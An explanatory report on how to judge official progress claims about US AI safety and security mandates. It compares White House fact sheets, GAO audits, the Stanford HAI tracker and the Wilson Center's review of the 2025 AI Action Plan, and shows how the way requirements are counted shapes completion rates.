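# Evaluating Government Progress Reports on AI Safety and Security Mandates

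## What is an official progress report on AI safety, and what is it meant to show?

An official progress report is an account, written by or for a government body, of how far that body has carried out its instructions. Since 2023, presidents, legislatures and budget offices have given agencies many instructions about artificial intelligence (AI). Some are meant to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons, break into computers or disrupt power grids. The resulting reports are often the only public sign of whether the agencies did the work.

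The White House published one such report in October 2024, a year after President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI. It announced that agencies had "completed on schedule each action" that the order set for its first year, "more than one hundred in all".

A reader can conclude less from this claim than it might seem. The White House was reporting on its own administration, so the claim rests only on the word of the body being judged. It covers only the tasks that fell due within twelve months. The statement describes only some of the most significant accomplishments, so a reader cannot use it to check all hundred actions. Even if the claim is entirely true, it does not show that anyone is safer, because an agency can complete an action, such as publishing guidance, without improving safety.

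### Where the instructions come from

Nobody can judge an agency's progress without knowing what it had to do. This is set by its mandate, a binding instruction in a law, an executive order or an official directive. A mandate can be divided into requirements, the smallest parts that an outsider can check separately. Each requirement consists of one body, one task and, if the mandate gives one, a deadline.

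A good starting point for the United States is *Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2025 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three documents from the president's budget office, and counted 94 government-wide AI requirements that were current in July 2025. The total depends heavily on how they are counted. GAO counted the requirement that every agency have a chief AI officer as one entry, though an outsider would have to check it agency by agency, and 51 of the 94 entries apply to federal agencies at large in this way. GAO also left out instructions to a single department that had no government-wide effect.

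Of the 94 requirements, 35 come from statutes, 21 from executive orders and 38 from budget office memoranda. Fifty have no due date, so agencies can't be judged late or on time in meeting them. Most concern how agencies buy, run and keep records of their own AI systems, and few have much to do with biological weapons or power grids. The total is a fair guide to how much there is to report on, but it reveals very little about how well anyone is protected.

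How long a requirement lasts depends on its source. A statute stays in force whoever is president, until Congress repeals it or it reaches an expiry date set by Congress. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, contains duties that run until January 2031. The duty to run an AI centre of excellence at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, was due to lapse in December 2025.

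An executive order is an instruction from the president that agencies must follow, but the next president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. But two orders that Trump signed in 2019 and 2020 remained in force throughout Biden's term and still bound agencies in July 2025. One requires a White House committee to give expertise on AI to the National Council for the American Worker. Officials told GAO that the council no longer exists, but the order remains in effect, so the requirement stays on the list. It is hard to say what status a progress report should give this requirement.

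Presidents can also rescind their predecessors' memoranda. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence services that rescinded the Biden administration's policy, according to the news report *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026).

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, writes the detailed rules for agencies in numbered memoranda, which can be short-lived. OMB issued one on using AI in March 2024 and another on buying it in September 2024, then replaced both in April 2025. Some duties carried over, such as having a chief AI officer. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to update its guidance every two years until 2037, so a new administration can rewrite the guidance but cannot lawfully drop it.

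An action plan is weaker than any of these. The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. GAO describes the plan's contents as "recommended policy actions" and took none of GAO's 94 requirements from it. Trump had ordered his staff to write the plan, so writing it was required, but carrying it out is only recommended unless a law, an order or a memorandum requires some part of it.

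### The American mandates, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Instrument | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Biden gave agencies over 100 tasks on safe and responsible AI |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Trump revoked Order 14110 |
| 23 July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | The White House recommended policy actions to agencies |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Trump set tasks on cyber defence and advanced AI models, most of them due in 30 or 60 days |
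| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI |

Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), illustrates how an order's wording determines what a later report can show. Trump gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. An outsider can check whether that clearinghouse exists. He also gave the Secretary of War 30 days to "prioritize the cyber defense" of the department's systems by "taking appropriate and expeditious action", a requirement that almost any internal memo would satisfy.

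Other tasks in the order had 60-day deadlines. One was to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Because the process is classified, the public can check little of it. Another was to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so an outsider cannot sue an agency for missing a deadline under the order alone.

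The Super Intelligence Force is vaguer still. Trump announced it on social media and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that, a day after the announcement, Trump had not said what powers it would have. But its charter gives it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. It is to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend a stronger federal response under existing legal authorities. The deadline is about 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement.

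Trump has directed the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, so anyone looking for later progress reports will have to search for both terms. The White House unveiled its "super intelligence" order on 29 September 2026 together with an industry accord, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The accord is not a mandate, because it is a voluntary agreement with companies and doesn't instruct any agency.

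### Who writes the reports, and why

The October 2024 statement was a fact sheet, a report that White House staff write for the press and the public. The staff choose what goes in, and they want the president to get credit. Both administrations have used fact sheets in much the same way. Biden's staff wrote of "the boldest actions ever taken" against AI risks. Trump's staff called the June 2026 memorandum a "Historic Directive" in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on it, issued the day he signed it, when they had only intentions to report. Another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the same month, on cyber threats, mistakenly says Trump signed that memorandum in June 2025, a year too early. The error is harmless, but it suggests that nobody compared the two sheets.

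A legislature is a more demanding reader because it controls the agency's money and can question its officials. But the agency still writes the report and wants to look competent. Several requirements on GAO's list involve reporting to Congress. OMB, for example, must brief congressional committees every year until December 2027 on a set of AI pilot projects and their results, but a briefing need not produce a public document. The National AI Advisory Committee, whose members come from universities, companies and non-profit groups, must report to the president and Congress at least once every three years. Its duties include advising on whether the national AI initiative has met its goals. This makes the assessment somewhat independent of the agencies, although the Secretary of Commerce appoints the members and an interagency committee sets the metrics.

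In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, a minister may report progress in a statement to parliament. Civil servants usually draft the statement, but the minister answers for it and has a political reputation at stake. Unlike a fact sheet, the statement gives members a chance to question the minister.

The people who compile an agency's AI inventory also have an interest in what it reports, even though an inventory looks more neutral because it is only a list. American agencies must publish one each year of how they use AI. In December 2023, GAO reported that the inventories contained about 1,200 current and planned uses and that some of the data were incomplete or inaccurate. Under OMB's 2025 rules, an agency that classes a use as "high-impact" must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, provide human oversight, and stop using the system if it falls short of the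 minimum practices. Officials therefore have a reason to leave the label off, though they may not act on it.

A public dashboard is a web page where an agency or a central office shows the current status of its tasks, often as counts or coloured labels. It is easier to follow than a yearly document. But the office that runs it also chooses what to measure, and earlier figures can be lost when staff update the page, unless someone has saved a copy.

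An outside audit can give quite different results from an agency's own report. With its 2023 findings, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out federal AI requirements. By July 2025, about 19 months later, three agencies had implemented four of them. That is far short of the "each action" in the White House's October 2024 claim, but it doesn't contradict the claim, because GAO was mostly pursuing older laws and orders, and agencies were responding to an auditor's recommendations rather than a president's orders. OMB was solely responsible for 15 of the 94 requirements, more than any other single office, and its officials declined to meet GAO's staff for the 2025 review.

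### From activity to outcome

People who evaluate public programmes often describe them as a chain in which resources pay for activity, activity produces an output, the output should lead to an outcome, and the outcome should have some lasting effect. The rules on synthetic DNA that came out of Biden's order can illustrate each step.

Some companies make DNA to order from genetic sequences that customers send in. If a sequence belongs to a dangerous virus, the company that ships the DNA may have supplied part of a weapon. The worry is that AI could help more people work out what to order. Screening means checking both the sequence and the customer before shipping.

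The resources here were staff time and money in the agencies. A president's order does not supply the money. Trump made Order 14409, for example, "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning funds that Congress has voted. The activity was the drafting work of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The output was a finished screening framework, in which the office encouraged DNA makers to look for sequences that could threaten national security and to screen their customers. This was the accomplishment that the White House reported in October 2024, and it was a fair report of an output.

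The outcome would be a change outside the agencies, with fewer dangerous orders filled. In October 2024 that was still some way off. The framework was voluntary for suppliers, but starting in 2025 agencies would require the people they fund to buy only from suppliers that follow it. Laboratories would then have to change suppliers where necessary, and the suppliers would have to screen well enough to catch someone trying to evade them. The Department of Homeland Security had produced only an initial set of principles for judging whether screening works. The White House also gave no baseline for measuring change, such as the share of dangerous orders that suppliers were filling before the action.

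The lasting effect would be a lower chance of a deliberate epidemic. This is even harder to observe because such attacks are rare, so several years without one would be weak evidence that the screening works. A buyer without federal funding could also buy from a company that does not screen.

Officials can reasonably defend reporting only outputs. An agency controls what it drafts but not what DNA companies or their customers do, and a year is a short time in which to change an industry. It would therefore be unfair to judge the agency's diligence by whether the industry has responded yet. But a list of outputs does not help a reader who wants to know about the risk, and the word "completed" makes it easy to mistake the agency's diligence for a reduction in risk.

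The other safety entries in the October 2024 fact sheet fall at various points along the chain. An advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure had met three times that year, which is an activity. The Department of Homeland Security had issued safety guidelines for the owners of that infrastructure, which is an output. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to report to it every quarter, but a proposed rule does not yet bind anyone. The entry closest to an outcome is perhaps that developers had already begun telling the Commerce Department about their safety tests and their plans to train large models, under an older defence production law. Companies had responded to the order by handing over information, but the government's use of that information is a later step in the chain.

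## What did the White House mean when it said every action in the 2023 AI order was complete?

The White House usually meant that an agency had taken the step the order named, such as publishing a report or proposing a rule, and had reported this to the White House. Outside reviewers confirmed many of these claims but couldn't confirm others. At least two actions missed their deadlines. One framework came out five months late, and the Defense Department was still working on a pilot project it should have finished.

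### What the fact sheets claimed

The October 2024 statement was the last in a series. The White House published the first in January 2024, three months after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The second, in March, mainly announced new rules for agencies' own use of AI. The White House published the third, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), in April and the fourth in July.

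| Fact sheet | The claim | One of the listed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2024 (90 days) | Agencies "reported that they have completed all of the 90-day actions" | A draft rule for cloud companies, with effects only "if finalized as proposed" |
| 29 April 2024 (180 days) | Agencies "reported that they completed all of the 180-day actions" | A Defense Department pilot on which it had "made progress" |
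| 26 July 2024 (270 days) | Agencies "reported that they completed all of the 270-day actions" | A report that the Commerce Department had "prepared and will soon release" |
| 30 October 2024 (one year) | "Federal agencies have completed on schedule each action" | More than 250 AI hires |

In January, April and July, White House staff attributed the claim to the agencies. The statement that "agencies reported that they completed" the work is true if the agencies said so, whether or not they had finished. By October, the White House itself was saying the work was complete. That is a stronger claim, but the evidence, descriptions of selected accomplishments, was much the same.

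The January, April and July fact sheets didn't come with a full list either. Each pointed to a table of "many of the activities" agencies had completed. MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that the January table listed 29 actions, including three that agencies had finished early and seven that had no deadline. So 29 is not the number of actions that were due by then. The archived fact sheets also carry a warning that some links may no longer work, which makes the evidence harder to follow now.

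The White House's April fact sheet contradicts itself most clearly on the AI pilots. Biden had given the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to "complete an operational pilot project" using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. The fact sheet said that agencies had completed everything due by then, but a few paragraphs later it said that the Defense Department had "made progress" on its pilot. In July, the White House said that both departments had reported findings from their pilots, and that the April work had helped to "advance" them. The Defense Department probably completed its pilot after the deadline.

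Two items on the July list look unfinished. One is the Commerce Department's report on open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Biden had told Commerce to submit the report to him, not to publish it, so the work could have been complete even though the public had not yet seen it. The other is a set of guidelines on preventing misuse of AI models, which the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within Commerce, had only just released in draft for public comment. The guidelines are harder to call complete, although the order's wording included "developing" guidelines, which gives the White House a partial defense.

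Hiring is one of the few items with a reported number that can be compared with a target. In March 2024 the administration committed to hiring 100 AI professionals by that summer, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* (2024). A month later it reported over 150 hires, so either it had hired very quickly or it had nearly met the target when it set it. The April figure covered "AI and AI-enabling professionals", a group that included lawyers, programme managers and recruiters.

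### How many actions were there?

Checking a claim about "each action" requires a list of the actions. Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published one about two weeks after Biden signed the order. *By the Numbers* (2023) divides the order into 150 requirements, which more than 50 federal bodies were responsible for carrying out.

Someone else could reasonably count a different total. The 29 actions in the January table correspond to 31 of Stanford's requirements. In April, the White House divided one requirement, on theft of AI-related intellectual property, into three completed tasks. An agency or a reviewer can therefore change a completion rate just by splitting or merging entries.

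It is also easy to miss some actions. Kramer, Leavens and Scarlat (2024), in *Harnessing AI for efficient analysis of complex policy documents*, gave three volunteers with experience in health policy four hours for three tasks, one of which was to list every action due within six months. They found 73% of these actions on average, and everything they listed was correct, so a hurried reader is more likely to leave out actions than to list wrong ones.

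Stanford's count fits the White House's "more than one hundred". About 72% of the 150 requirements had deadlines, and 94% of those deadlines fell within the first year, so roughly 102 requirements were due by then. The October claim covered only that first year. It left out nearly a third of the order's requirements, including 42 with no deadline and about six with later ones.

### Why one test of completion isn't enough

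Stanford sorted the requirements using a scheme from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), an earlier study of how agencies had carried out AI mandates.

For a time-boxed requirement, meaning one with a deadline, a reviewer should record separately whether the agency did the task and whether it did so on time. If an agency publishes a required report six months late, the task is complete, but a claim that the agency finished "on schedule" is false.

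An open-ended requirement is a task with no due date. For example, Biden told DHS to set up an AI Safety and Security Board but didn't say when. A reviewer can check whether the board exists, but DHS could have put off creating it for years without missing a deadline.

An ongoing requirement is one that an agency must keep carrying out. For example, the State Department and DHS had to use their discretion to attract foreign AI experts. Such work is never complete in the ordinary sense, so a reviewer has to check it periodically and, ideally, measure how much the agency is doing.

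Some requirements combine a one-time deadline with a recurring duty. Agencies had 90 days to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, and then had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. Completing the first assessment, whatever its quality, does not show whether they completed the second.

The verb in an instruction also affects what counts as complete. Biden told the State Department to "consider" updating a list of skills that affects exchange visitors. Officials could do that in one meeting and still change nothing. The White House said the department had "evaluated steps" for an update, and Stanford found no public evidence either way. Only minutes or an announcement would probably have given an outsider such evidence.

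### What "complete" meant for three actions

Biden gave the Treasury 150 days to issue a public report on how financial institutions can manage the cybersecurity risks of AI. The Treasury released it on 27 March 2024, one day before the deadline, and the White House, the Treasury and Stanford HAI all counted the requirement as done. "Complete" here meant that the Treasury had published a report on the required subject, which anyone could check by opening it. It didn't mean that any bank had followed the advice, which Biden hadn't required.

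Biden gave Commerce 90 days to propose regulations for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The regulations would require them to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Commerce published the proposal on Monday, 29 January 2024, the day after a Sunday deadline. Stanford agreed that this satisfied the requirement, because the order called only for a proposal, but no cloud company had to report anything when the White House counted the action as complete.

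DHS had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to send the president a report with recommendations. In April 2024 the department announced that it had finished, but it released only selected findings. Stanford accepted those findings as enough evidence to mark the requirement implemented, which seems fair as a judgement that a report existed. But the order also specified what the report should contain, including an assessment of which types of model pose a risk, and readers can't tell from selected findings whether the department covered all of it. For this requirement, "complete" meant that the president had received a report, according to DHS.

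All three claims were reasonable readings of the order. Each counts as one completed action, although they describe quite different amounts of progress.

### What Stanford could confirm

Stanford's tracker has three status columns: what the White House said, what the responsible agency said, and what an outsider could verify. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*, the researchers marked a requirement "implemented" only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House fact sheets. "In progress" covered partial completion, unclear progress and duties that need continuing work. They used "not verifiably implemented" when they couldn't find conclusive evidence, so the agency may still have acted.

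| Stanford's finding | Due within 90 days | Due within 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 11 (52%) | 49 (71%) |
| In progress | 8 (38%) | 11 (16%) |
| Not verifiably implemented | 2 (10%) | 9 (13%) |
| Total the White House claimed as complete | 21 | 69 |

The 69 requirements include the earlier 21. Across the whole order, Stanford had confirmed 54 of the 150 requirements by the second check and found another 25 in progress.

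The 90-day success rate depends on whether requirements still in progress count. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) counted them along with those that agencies had implemented, and reported a "90 percent success rate". A later summary, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, said the institute could confirm implementation of only 52% of the same 21 requirements. The 52% figure is the better test of the White House's claim, because the White House had said "completed".

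The fact sheet was the only evidence for some claims. The White House said that the Department of Transportation had set up a new AI working group and directed several councils to give advice, but Stanford could find nothing else to support this. There is no obvious security reason to keep a transport working group secret, so the department could presumably have confirmed the claim with a short notice on its website.

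Secrecy is easier to defend for some other requirements. DHS didn't publish the details of the infrastructure risk assessments, and Commerce didn't say which AI developers had to report to it. Stanford marked these requirements "in progress" and acknowledged that fuller disclosure of the risk assessments could harm national security.

In other cases Stanford had evidence but disagreed with the White House about what it proved. Biden had told DHS to publish a guide to immigration options for AI experts "in multiple relevant languages". DHS published a guide, and the White House counted the requirement as complete. Stanford's reviewers couldn't find a way to switch languages on the page, so they marked it "in progress". They were right to check the order's wording, even on a small detail.

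Stanford's verdict on a biosecurity study is more debatable. Biden gave the Defense Department 120 days to contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of AI and biological risks. The White House said the department had signed the contract, but Stanford marked the requirement "in progress" because the Academies were still forming a committee. Which of them was right depends on whether the requirement was only to sign a contract or also included the study.

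The tracker has errors of its own. Stanford's reviewers found no statement on whether DHS had modernised immigration rules for AI experts, and marked that requirement as unverifiable. But in another row they quoted a DHS web page where the department said it had "clarified and modernized policies" for the visa categories named in the requirement. They also marked the duty to attract foreign experts as "implemented", although under their own definition a continuing duty should stay "in progress".

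A bigger limitation is that Stanford last updated the statuses in June 2024, so its figures can't be used to check the White House's July claim or the October claim of more than one hundred completed actions. The 71% covers only the first six months and shouldn't be quoted as a result for the whole year.

### The record before 2023

The 2023 order looks better when compared with earlier AI mandates. In late 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho examined three: Trump's executive orders of 2019 and 2020 and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split these into 45 requirements and searched public sources for evidence on each, resolving ambiguities in the agencies' favour.

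Researchers found that agencies had implemented about 27% of the requirements and had failed to implement 16% by the deadline. They couldn't tell whether agencies had implemented the remaining 58%. Their paper's summary table gives the same percentages but appears to swap the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented". Agencies had met none of the Act's four requirements with deadlines. Some of the work they did complete was very late. For example, the president's budget office issued a memorandum on regulating AI about 16 months after it was due.

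The researchers then looked closely at two requirements that applied to many agencies. One called for plans on regulating AI. Of 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan, only five had done so. Among those five, the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services had listed 11 relevant laws and four planned regulatory actions, a difference that a simple count of plans does not show.

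The other requirement was to publish an inventory of AI uses. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 76% had no inventory, but some of them may have had no AI to list. Lawrence and colleagues therefore checked 49 that were already known to use AI and found that 47% of those had no inventory. The second figure is more informative because a lack of AI to list could not easily explain those missing inventories.

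The researchers acknowledged that their study was limited because they saw only public evidence and gave every requirement equal weight. Several agencies published inventories after the first version of the study came out in December 2022. The researchers welcomed this, but warned that a measure stops being reliable once agencies treat it as the goal.

Reporting had clearly improved by 2024. Biden's order had more specific tasks and deadlines, and the White House published regular updates. Stanford's RegLab, which studies regulation, found in a follow-up on the budget office's 2024 AI rules that 19 of 24 large agencies had posted their compliance plans on time. The earlier rate for regulatory plans, five out of 41, was very low, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because they measure different requirements.

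### What GAO found with access to records

The strongest support for the White House's claim came from GAO, which could ask agencies for documents and interview their officials. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (September 2024) examined 13 of the order's requirements and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

GAO's auditors had no obvious reason to favor the president, so their confirmation is meaningful. They could also check things that Stanford could not. For example, Biden had told a board that funds government technology to "consider" giving priority to AI projects. Officials told GAO that the board had discussed this at two meetings in November 2023. The board later invited proposals, and six agencies had submitted them by June 2024, which makes the officials' account more believable.

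But the 13 requirements GAO checked, all of them complete, are not a fair sample of the order. GAO chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. Agencies are most likely to complete requirements like these, and auditors can most easily check them. All 13 concerned management, staffing or coordination, such as setting up councils and issuing guidance on pay. None came from the order's section on AI safety and security, so the audit doesn't show whether agencies did that work.

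GAO also tested whether agencies had done the work by June 2024, not whether they had done it on time. Biden had given the General Services Administration until January 2024 to issue a framework for deciding which new technologies to put first in federal security checks on cloud services. The agency issued it on 27 June, and GAO counted the requirement as fully implemented, which was correct by its own test. But on 29 April the White House had said that agencies completed "each 90-day, 120-day, and 150-day action on time". That was untrue of this action unless the White House was counting an earlier draft.

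One of GAO's ratings looks generous. The order required the budget office to issue yearly instructions for agencies' AI inventories, and to expand them where appropriate. GAO rated this "fully implemented" based on instructions from early 2023, before Biden signed the order, and a draft update from March 2024. The office didn't expect to issue the final version until the end of the year. Even an auditor with access to records has to judge whether a draft is enough, and here GAO was about as lenient as the White House.

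### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy. Revoking the order therefore ended its instructions to agencies but didn't automatically cancel everything they had produced.

Trump's revocation of the order ended several duties before they fell due. Agencies had until 22 January at the latest, no more than two days after the revocation, to review whether their public data could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The second yearly round of infrastructure risk assessments would have been due about a week after the revocation. The National Science Foundation had until April 2025 to establish at least four new AI research institutes, and the White House had announced two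 by October 2024. Commerce's continuing duty to collect safety information from AI developers also lost its basis in the order.

Finished documents were more likely to outlast the order. The Treasury had already published its report for banks, which could still be read when the order was no longer in force. Some authorities also had their own expiry dates. For example, the government's personnel office had allowed agencies to hire AI specialists through a faster process until the end of 2028, unless it ended this sooner. The budget office's March 2024 rules on using AI didn't last, although some of the duties in them did.

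It is harder to tell which documents officials kept using. Stanford stopped updating its tracker after the revocation, and a report can stay online for years without anyone following it. A reviewer would have to look for later guidance, contracts or rules that rely on the document.

When Trump revoked the order, Commerce had not finished either of its two main proposed rules, the September 2024 proposal for quarterly reports from AI developers and the cloud rule. An older executive order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services still gave Commerce some basis for regulating cloud companies, but the revocation removed the instruction to make them report foreign AI training. The White House had been right to count the cloud proposal as complete in January 2024, though a year later cloud companies still didn't have to file any reports under it.

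## How much of the 2025 AI Action Plan can outsiders confirm?

Thirteen months after the White House published the plan, outsiders could confirm that agencies had finished about 7% of its recommendations and at least partly finished about 68%. For the remaining third or so, there wasn't enough public evidence to tell. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, published these figures in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which divides the plan into 103 recommendations.

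The plan is only advice, but the day it came out, Trump signed three executive orders that turned some of its recommendations into instructions. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the orders covered data centre permits, AI exports and political bias in AI models the government buys.

### What the reviewers counted

The Wilson Center's reviewers gave credit only for work they could verify publicly, up to 27 August 2026. They found that the administration had "completed a public administrative output" for seven recommendations, partially implemented 54, and had work in progress on nine. They could not publicly verify work on the other 33.

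Even the seven are only outputs, not evidence of better results. The General Services Administration now offers agencies purchasing tools and negotiated access to commercial AI systems, much as the plan recommended, and this is one of the clearest outputs in the review. But GAO found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration itself, weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. The Wilson Center reviewers still found little evidence of better buying across government.

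The Commerce Department made considerable progress on the export programme, but few results were visible outside government. One of Trump's three orders required the department to set up a programme to promote packages of American AI hardware, models and software abroad. Commerce did so and received 78 applications. By the cutoff date, it hadn't publicly named any package it would support, and the reviewers found no public financing commitment for one.

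The reviewers found the evidence strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing an "administrative artifact", such as guidance or a request for information. It was weaker where a recommendation depended on construction, money from Congress, coordination between agencies, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. For example, the Labor Department could publish an AI literacy framework by itself. At the government's Savannah River site in South Carolina, officials had chosen a company to negotiate a data centre lease, but they still had to agree the lease and complete permitting and safety reviews.

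The people who draft a plan can therefore influence its completion rate before anyone starts work. The White House recommended making federal land available for data centres. If it had recommended publishing a list of suitable sites, the Energy Department would already have finished.

Some recommendations, such as collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign AI projects, would leave few public traces even if agencies carried them out fully. Others should be easier to see, such as a mechanism for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The reviewers could not find one, though they acknowledged that some biosecurity work might not be public.

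The reviewers were fairly sympathetic to the administration. They blamed the lack of finished infrastructure mainly on how hard it has become to build in America, so hostility is unlikely to explain the low number of completed outputs. They called their review an "audit", but a research institute has no right to inspect agency records, and finding out what happened to the other 33 would require that right.

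### One record, several percentages

The same four counts support very different headlines.

| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7 of 103 | 7% |
| Complete or partial | 61 of 103 | 59% |
| Any visible progress | 70 of 103 | 68% |
| Complete, leaving out unverifiable items | 7 of 70 | 10% |
| Complete or partial, leaving out unverifiable items | 61 of 70 | 87% |
| Complete, if every unverifiable item were in fact complete | 40 of 103 | 39% |

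An official could truthfully write that agencies had made progress on more than two thirds of the plan's recommendations, or that they had at least partly carried out nearly nine in ten of those with public evidence. An opponent could truthfully write that outsiders could confirm the completion of only about one in 15 of all the recommendations. But the opponent couldn't say that 93% of the plan was unfinished, because nobody outside government knows the status of the 33 unverifiable recommendations.

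The 39% figure assumes that agencies finished all 33 items for which evidence is missing. Even then, more than 60% of the plan would still be incomplete by the reviewers' ratings. The true figure could be higher only if agencies had also finished some of the work that the reviewers rated partial or in progress, which is possible for classified work. But agencies usually want credit for what they finish, so 39% is probably much too high.

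A report can avoid most of this trouble by printing all four counts and the total. Readers can then calculate any percentage they need and see when a press release has used the most flattering one.

The comparison between the two administrations also depends on which percentage is used. After about eight months, Stanford's researchers had confirmed 36% of the requirements in Biden's order as implemented, far better than the 7% for Trump's plan after thirteen months. But if work in progress also counts, Biden's order scores 53% and Trump's plan 68%.

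Neither result is a fair ranking. Biden's order was binding, while much of Trump's plan was advice. The two teams also divided up the work differently and used different definitions.

### How the list changes the score

Sources differ on how many recommendations the plan contains. The White House announced "over 90" policy actions, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025). A year later, GovCIO Media's news article *One Year Later* still put the number at "more than 90". The Wilson Center's count of 103 may also be right, because the total depends on how a reviewer splits the tasks, as it did with Biden's order.

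The plan's entry on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can be counted as one task or two. According to AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the entry recommends reviewing all the investigations that the commission began under Biden, then all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions. If officials finish only the first review, an evaluator who treats the entry as one task will mark it partial, while one who splits it will mark one task complete and the other incomplete.

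Splitting recommendations could change the overall result a great deal. If someone divided each of the 54 partial recommendations into a finished half and an unfinished half, the list would grow to 157 items, 61 of them complete. The completion rate would rise from 7% to 39% (by coincidence, the same figure as in the table), although no agency had done any more work. The share that was complete or partial would fall from 59% to 39%.

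Overlapping recommendations cause the opposite problem. The White House recommended a new national strategic plan for AI research. In two other recommendations, it said the plan should prioritize new kinds of AI research and making AI systems easier to understand and control, respectively. One publication could therefore earn credit for three recommendations, or nearly 3% of the total.

A simple count also gives every recommendation the same weight, just under 1% of the total. One recommendation is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to hold meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year. Another is for several agencies to invest in automated laboratories. Two meetings cost very little, while the National Science Foundation has announced a $400 million network of such laboratories, funded mostly by the foundation itself.

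Weighting by cost wouldn't solve this, because some of the cheapest tasks may matter most for security. For example, the White House recommended revising the government's instructions for responding to cyber incidents so that security officers consult their agency's AI chief. This would cost little but could matter a lot during an attack. Weighting by importance is better in principle, but reviewers would disagree about the weights. It is probably best to publish the plain count alongside the status of a few important recommendations, chosen before looking at the results.

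Agencies can also get credit for work they began before the plan. The Wilson Center reviewers noted that the Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025, three months before the White House published the plan. The department picked four for the first round after the plan was published. Only that selection counts as progress since the plan.

Progress made before the plan is harder to separate from progress made since in the case of the research computing programme that the plan recommends expanding. The National Science Foundation says the programme has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. But it was already running as a pilot when the White House wrote the plan, and the totals don't show how many of these people it reached afterwards. A reviewer needs to know where each task stood on the day of publication and count only what has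 changed since. GAO had the same problem with the inventory instructions that predated Biden's order.

Reviewers also have to decide what a recommendation means. The Wilson Center reviewers wrote that the government had not created the plan's proposed market for computing power, where buyers could purchase it at short notice or agree a price in advance. But AGORA's text says only that the government "can accelerate the maturation" of such a market by working with industry. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to finance computing power. If federal officials had helped to arrange them, a lenient reviewer might have called that partial progress.

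Some recommendations have no clear end. The White House recommended that its science office ask businesses and the public which regulations hold AI back, and then work with agencies "to take appropriate action". Reviewers can easily confirm that the office asked in September 2025, but careful reviewers could disagree about whether the action that followed was enough.

Counting how many of the 103 recommendations agencies followed can also miss what the government did instead, and it doesn't show how well the government responded to dangers that appeared after the July 2025 plan. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) says the White House's approach to security weaknesses has moved away from the plan. In June 2026, for example, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to one of Anthropic's AI models after the company's partners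 reported ways around its safeguards.

### Who is responsible for each task

A count of finished recommendations does little to explain why the others aren't finished. CSET's (2025) tracker helps with this by listing the responsible body, the supporting organisations and the type of action needed for each of the plan's main provisions.

The plan often doesn't name the body responsible for an action, which makes progress harder for outsiders to confirm. For example, it doesn't say who should carry out the reviews in the Federal Trade Commission entry or who should update the procurement guidelines. When no agency is named, each one can assume that the task belongs to another.

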